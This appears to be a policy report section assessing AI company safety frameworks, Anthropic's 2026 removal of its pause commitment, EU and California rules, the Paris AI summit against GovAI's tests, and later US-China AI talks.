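How much the public would learn from a review depends on its form. In the least demanding version, one of the big four accounting firms looks at documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but need not publish the result or delay anything. In the most demanding version, the accountants work with technical experts each year to examine the company's systems as well as its paperwork. The company publishes a summary and delays certain decisions until it complies in key areas. Outsiders could rely only on the result of a review close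 to the most demanding version.

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues leave the question of whether the framework is any good to a separate "adequacy review". A company with loose promises could therefore pass a compliance review easily, because wording such as "we may consider pausing" leaves a reviewer almost nothing to check.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

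On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that had scored highest in SaferAI's study. The old version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

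Anthropic (2026) reports mixed results from its old policy. It says the policy pushed it to build better filters to stop its models from helping with biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that a voluntary promise can change behaviour while the burden of keeping it is manageable. The thresholds worked less well because no one could tell whether models that came close had crossed them, so the company's case for wider action was weak.

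Anthropic also removed its threshold for models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher, along with a promise to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks. It kept a higher threshold, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. At that level, it says developers should make a "strong argument" for safety, much as Buhl and colleagues had wanted, but this is only a recommendation to the industry.

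The new policy is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to hold back models that it could not make safe enough, although Anthropic did explain the change publicly, as the commitments require. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety commitments.

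Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, were more forgiving. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and noted that a footnote in the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also welcomed its new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall risk from its models and explain its decisions to proceed. But they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would weaken their promises without offering anything in return. The reports also rely mostly on the company's word, since outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, to version 3.4, according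 to METR's list, *Published company policies*.

### From promises to law

Governments have begun to require frameworks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which Anderljung helped draw up as a vice-chair. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code, as METR quotes it, requires measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. That rules out some of the vagueness that SaferAI found.

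California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law adds the penalty that the Seoul commitments lacked, but each company still writes much of what it has to obey. Precise promises make violations easier to detect, so the fine could encourage companies to promise less.

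Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their voluntary promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Two months later, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from that voluntary policy.

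## What the Paris summit delivered, judged by GovAI's three tests

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was the companies' deadline for publishing safety frameworks, but the frameworks were almost absent from the official programme. More than 1,000 people, including several dozen heads of state, came from over 100 countries. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, President Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI rather than concern about managing its risks. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. France said it had secured more than €109 billion of investment, and the European Commission offered €50 billion on top of €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged.

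### The final statement

The summit ended with a short statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full. Its six priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets and limiting AI's environmental damage. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second priority. In a later paragraph, signatories say AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", but the only risks they promise there to keep addressing are those to "information integrity". The statement does not mention frontier AI or the catastrophic harm that governments had acknowledged at Bletchley Park.

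The practical results were mostly on other subjects. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI. Signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run by the International Energy Agency. They also wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 and Climate Action counts 63, perhaps because some governments signed late. By any of these counts, about twice as many signed as at Bletchley. The number of African countries rose from three to seven, which is some evidence that the French approach reached governments the earlier summits had not. But six of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley are missing from Canada's list: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States.

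### Why Britain and the United States refused

The British and American refusals to sign the statement got most of the press attention, and the two governments had different reasons. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on harder questions of national security. The United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, which France had put in.

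Vice President JD Vance represented the United States and used his first speech abroad to set out the new administration's position. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that hasty legislation could kill the technology, and attacked European rules on online content and data protection. He offered to work with partners, but not with authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance, which CSIS took as a reference to China. Vance left without hearing the next speaker, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

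### Safety at the side events

Safety was still discussed plenty in Paris, but mostly at the roughly 100 side events. Some of these dealt with humans losing control of frontier AI, and Yoshua Bengio presented the risks at many of them. In *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Riana Pfefferkorn was struck by the depth of the safety research presented, much of which concerned harms that were already happening. She also heard worries about whether the United States would keep its leading role among the safety institutes.

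People who wanted governments to act on severe risks were disappointed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was so vague. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

No GovAI researcher appears to have published a verdict on the Paris summit. The scores below are therefore this report's own, based on the January 2025 tests of Dennis and colleagues, who might have scored the summit more leniently or more harshly.

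### The future of the series

The summit series continued after Paris, which was the minimum the first test required. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the one after that in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

But the future of the summit series was less certain in Paris than this suggests. The final statement lists several forthcoming AI events, including meetings in Kigali and Thailand, but not a summit in India. CSIS could describe India only as the expected host. Some European officials told CSIS that Paris had produced so little that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, and would rather work through the United Nations and other existing bodies.

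Dennis and colleagues also wanted participants to settle how often to meet and to choose hosts two summits ahead. Governments did neither in the text they signed. The gaps between summits have since grown. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley and Paris less than nine months after Seoul, but New Delhi came a year after Paris, and Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. This last gap is longer than both the six to nine months Dennis and colleagues suggested and the yearly cycle Velasco and colleagues preferred. A company that weakens its framework soon after one summit could now have more than a year before the next.

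On scope, Paris delivered close to the opposite of the focus the authors had asked for, since its statement treated safety as one concern among many. The 2027 Geneva summit doesn't look like a return to the old focus either. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that Switzerland would stress participation by all countries, including developing ones, and better links between standards, science and practical uses. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss government set out a broad outline for the meeting in August 2026.

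Rösti announced the Geneva dates at another new forum, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries in July 2026. Signatories in Paris had reaffirmed their commitment to starting that dialogue. Because the summit series has a broad agenda, it now competes with a larger forum that covers similar topics, an overlap Velasco had warned about. Paris met the first test's requirement for continuity but delivered almost none of what was supposed to make continuity worthwhile.

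### Attendance and agreement by the two powers

The United States sent its vice president to Paris, and China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing. If the second test is about attendance, Paris passed it more clearly than many would have predicted three weeks earlier, when Dennis and colleagues were unsure whether the Trump administration would take part in such meetings.

GovAI also wanted China and the United States to renew their commitments. China signed the Paris statement after staying out of the Seoul Declaration, but the United States, which had joined the declaration, refused to sign in Paris. China's signature is worth having, although the statement set no specific requirements for governments on frontier AI. China's announcement of a new body, in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, is better evidence of its interest, though CSIS notes that the body works differently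 from the British and American institutes.

France did not make security a core agenda item, so nobody properly tried the advice of Dennis and colleagues for keeping the United States involved. Britain's complaint suggests that more on national security might have won its signature. It is harder to say the same of the United States, because its reported objections would have remained unless France had also removed much of what France cared about. The wording on inclusion and the environment that suited France's wider audience seems to have been part of what put the Americans off.

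### What became of earlier promises

Paris did worst on the third test, even though that test asked for little more than locking in earlier promises.

| What Dennis and colleagues hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Companies update attendees on their safety frameworks | No company presented its framework at the event, according to CSIS |
| More signatories to the Seoul commitments, especially from China | Four companies joined days earlier, including 01.AI and MiniMax from China, but not Baidu, Alibaba or ByteDance |
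| Countries renew their support for the International AI Safety Report | The first full report came out about a week before the summit, but the final statement does not mention it |
| The safety institutes announce new joint research and their next meeting | The final statement does not mention the network |

Signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic texts, noting something is about the weakest way to acknowledge it. The signatories did not ask companies to report back, set a date for updated frameworks or mention the companies that had missed the deadline.

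CSIS writes that many companies had kept their promise but used the stage in Paris to talk about innovation and show new products. This matters more than the wording of the statement, because a summit deadline was useful mainly because governments and competitors would be watching when it arrived. Hardly anyone on the main stage in Paris was paying attention to it.

The statement doesn't mention the network, but it is not a complete record of that week, and the institutes may still have worked together. The report also continued, with a second edition in 2026, although the statement did not renew its mandate. But Dennis and colleagues wanted the world to track such work at the summit, and that did not happen in Paris.

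### Abandonment or adaptation?

Rob Reich, a senior fellow at Stanford HAI, saw the Paris summit as "a major shift in AI governance" away from risk and towards opportunity and national self-interest, and thought safety had become an afterthought. On this reading, France took over a forum with a clear purpose and abandoned that purpose. A kinder reading is that the old agenda was already lost once the Trump administration took office, and that France at least kept the forum going, with more countries taking part.

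The timing is evidence against the kinder reading of why France acted. France had planned its five tracks by November 2024, before the new administration took office, and Bouverot had already criticised the focus on safety. Reich himself also leaves the change of president out of his explanation. He attributes the shift to French ambition, the open-source AI movement, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had just intensified worries about competition.

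The kinder reading is the better account of what was possible by February 2025. It is hard to imagine Vance signing a declaration about severe AI risks in the same week as his speech. Britain renamed its safety institute within days of the summit, so the retreat from the word "safety" went beyond France and the United States. The wider agenda also brought in more signatories. Fei-Fei Li, the co-director of Stanford HAI, gave the opening keynote and found the event energising because so many leaders now recognised the importance of AI.

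Still, American reluctance cannot explain how the summit treated the company frameworks. Companies made the Seoul commitments themselves, and France did not need an American signature to give them an hour on stage to present what they had published. Bouverot had even wanted the summit to take stock of such promises, but the hosts dropped that part of the old agenda.

Although the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, a short text on security might have had a better chance, because the United States reportedly objected to multilateralism and to several themes unrelated to severe risks. Nobody tried such a text in Paris, and it would probably have disappointed many of the countries France had invited.

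### Was the series the only forum for the leading powers?

Dennis and colleagues based much of their case on the claim that the series "appears to be the only current forum" for meaningful coordinated action by the leading AI powers. That was a little too strong even in January 2025. Two months earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). A meeting between two presidents is not a forum, and one sentence about nuclear weapons is not coordinated action on AI safety, but the agreement showed that the two governments could settle something about AI without a summit host.

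By late 2026, the United States and China had a standing arrangement of their own. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by CISS at Tsinghua University. The first talks took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called them the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

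After the visit, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks also mentions jointly preventing AI misuse.

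Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel may not have been working by mid-November. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he still hoped the two countries would build a channel for reporting risks and exchange views on how to test models, according to the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026).

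Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, but Bessent described it in two ways. One version covers "any military decisions", while the other only rules out launching a major operation without human involvement, which would leave a great deal to machines. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

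The talks have clearly made the claim that the summit series is the only forum out of date, though they have produced little that anyone could check. They also cover different subjects from the summits. The incident channel and the military understanding are between two governments, and nothing announced so far gives companies, other countries or independent scientists a role. Discussing how to test models would be closer to the safety institutes' work, but Bessent mentioned this only as a hope.

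The new talks also help to explain the American position in Paris. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, supported the dialogue with China but insisted that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. A government with this view may be willing to discuss AI risks with its main rival but still refuse to sign a statement with sixty others. A better agenda alone is therefore less likely to have won American agreement in Paris, although the administration's position in late 2026 is an imperfect guide to what it would have accepted in February 2025.

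If so, the summit series is more useful for getting companies to make public promises and report on them, the area where the two governments' talks have least to offer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, six months before the next AI summit opens in Geneva.
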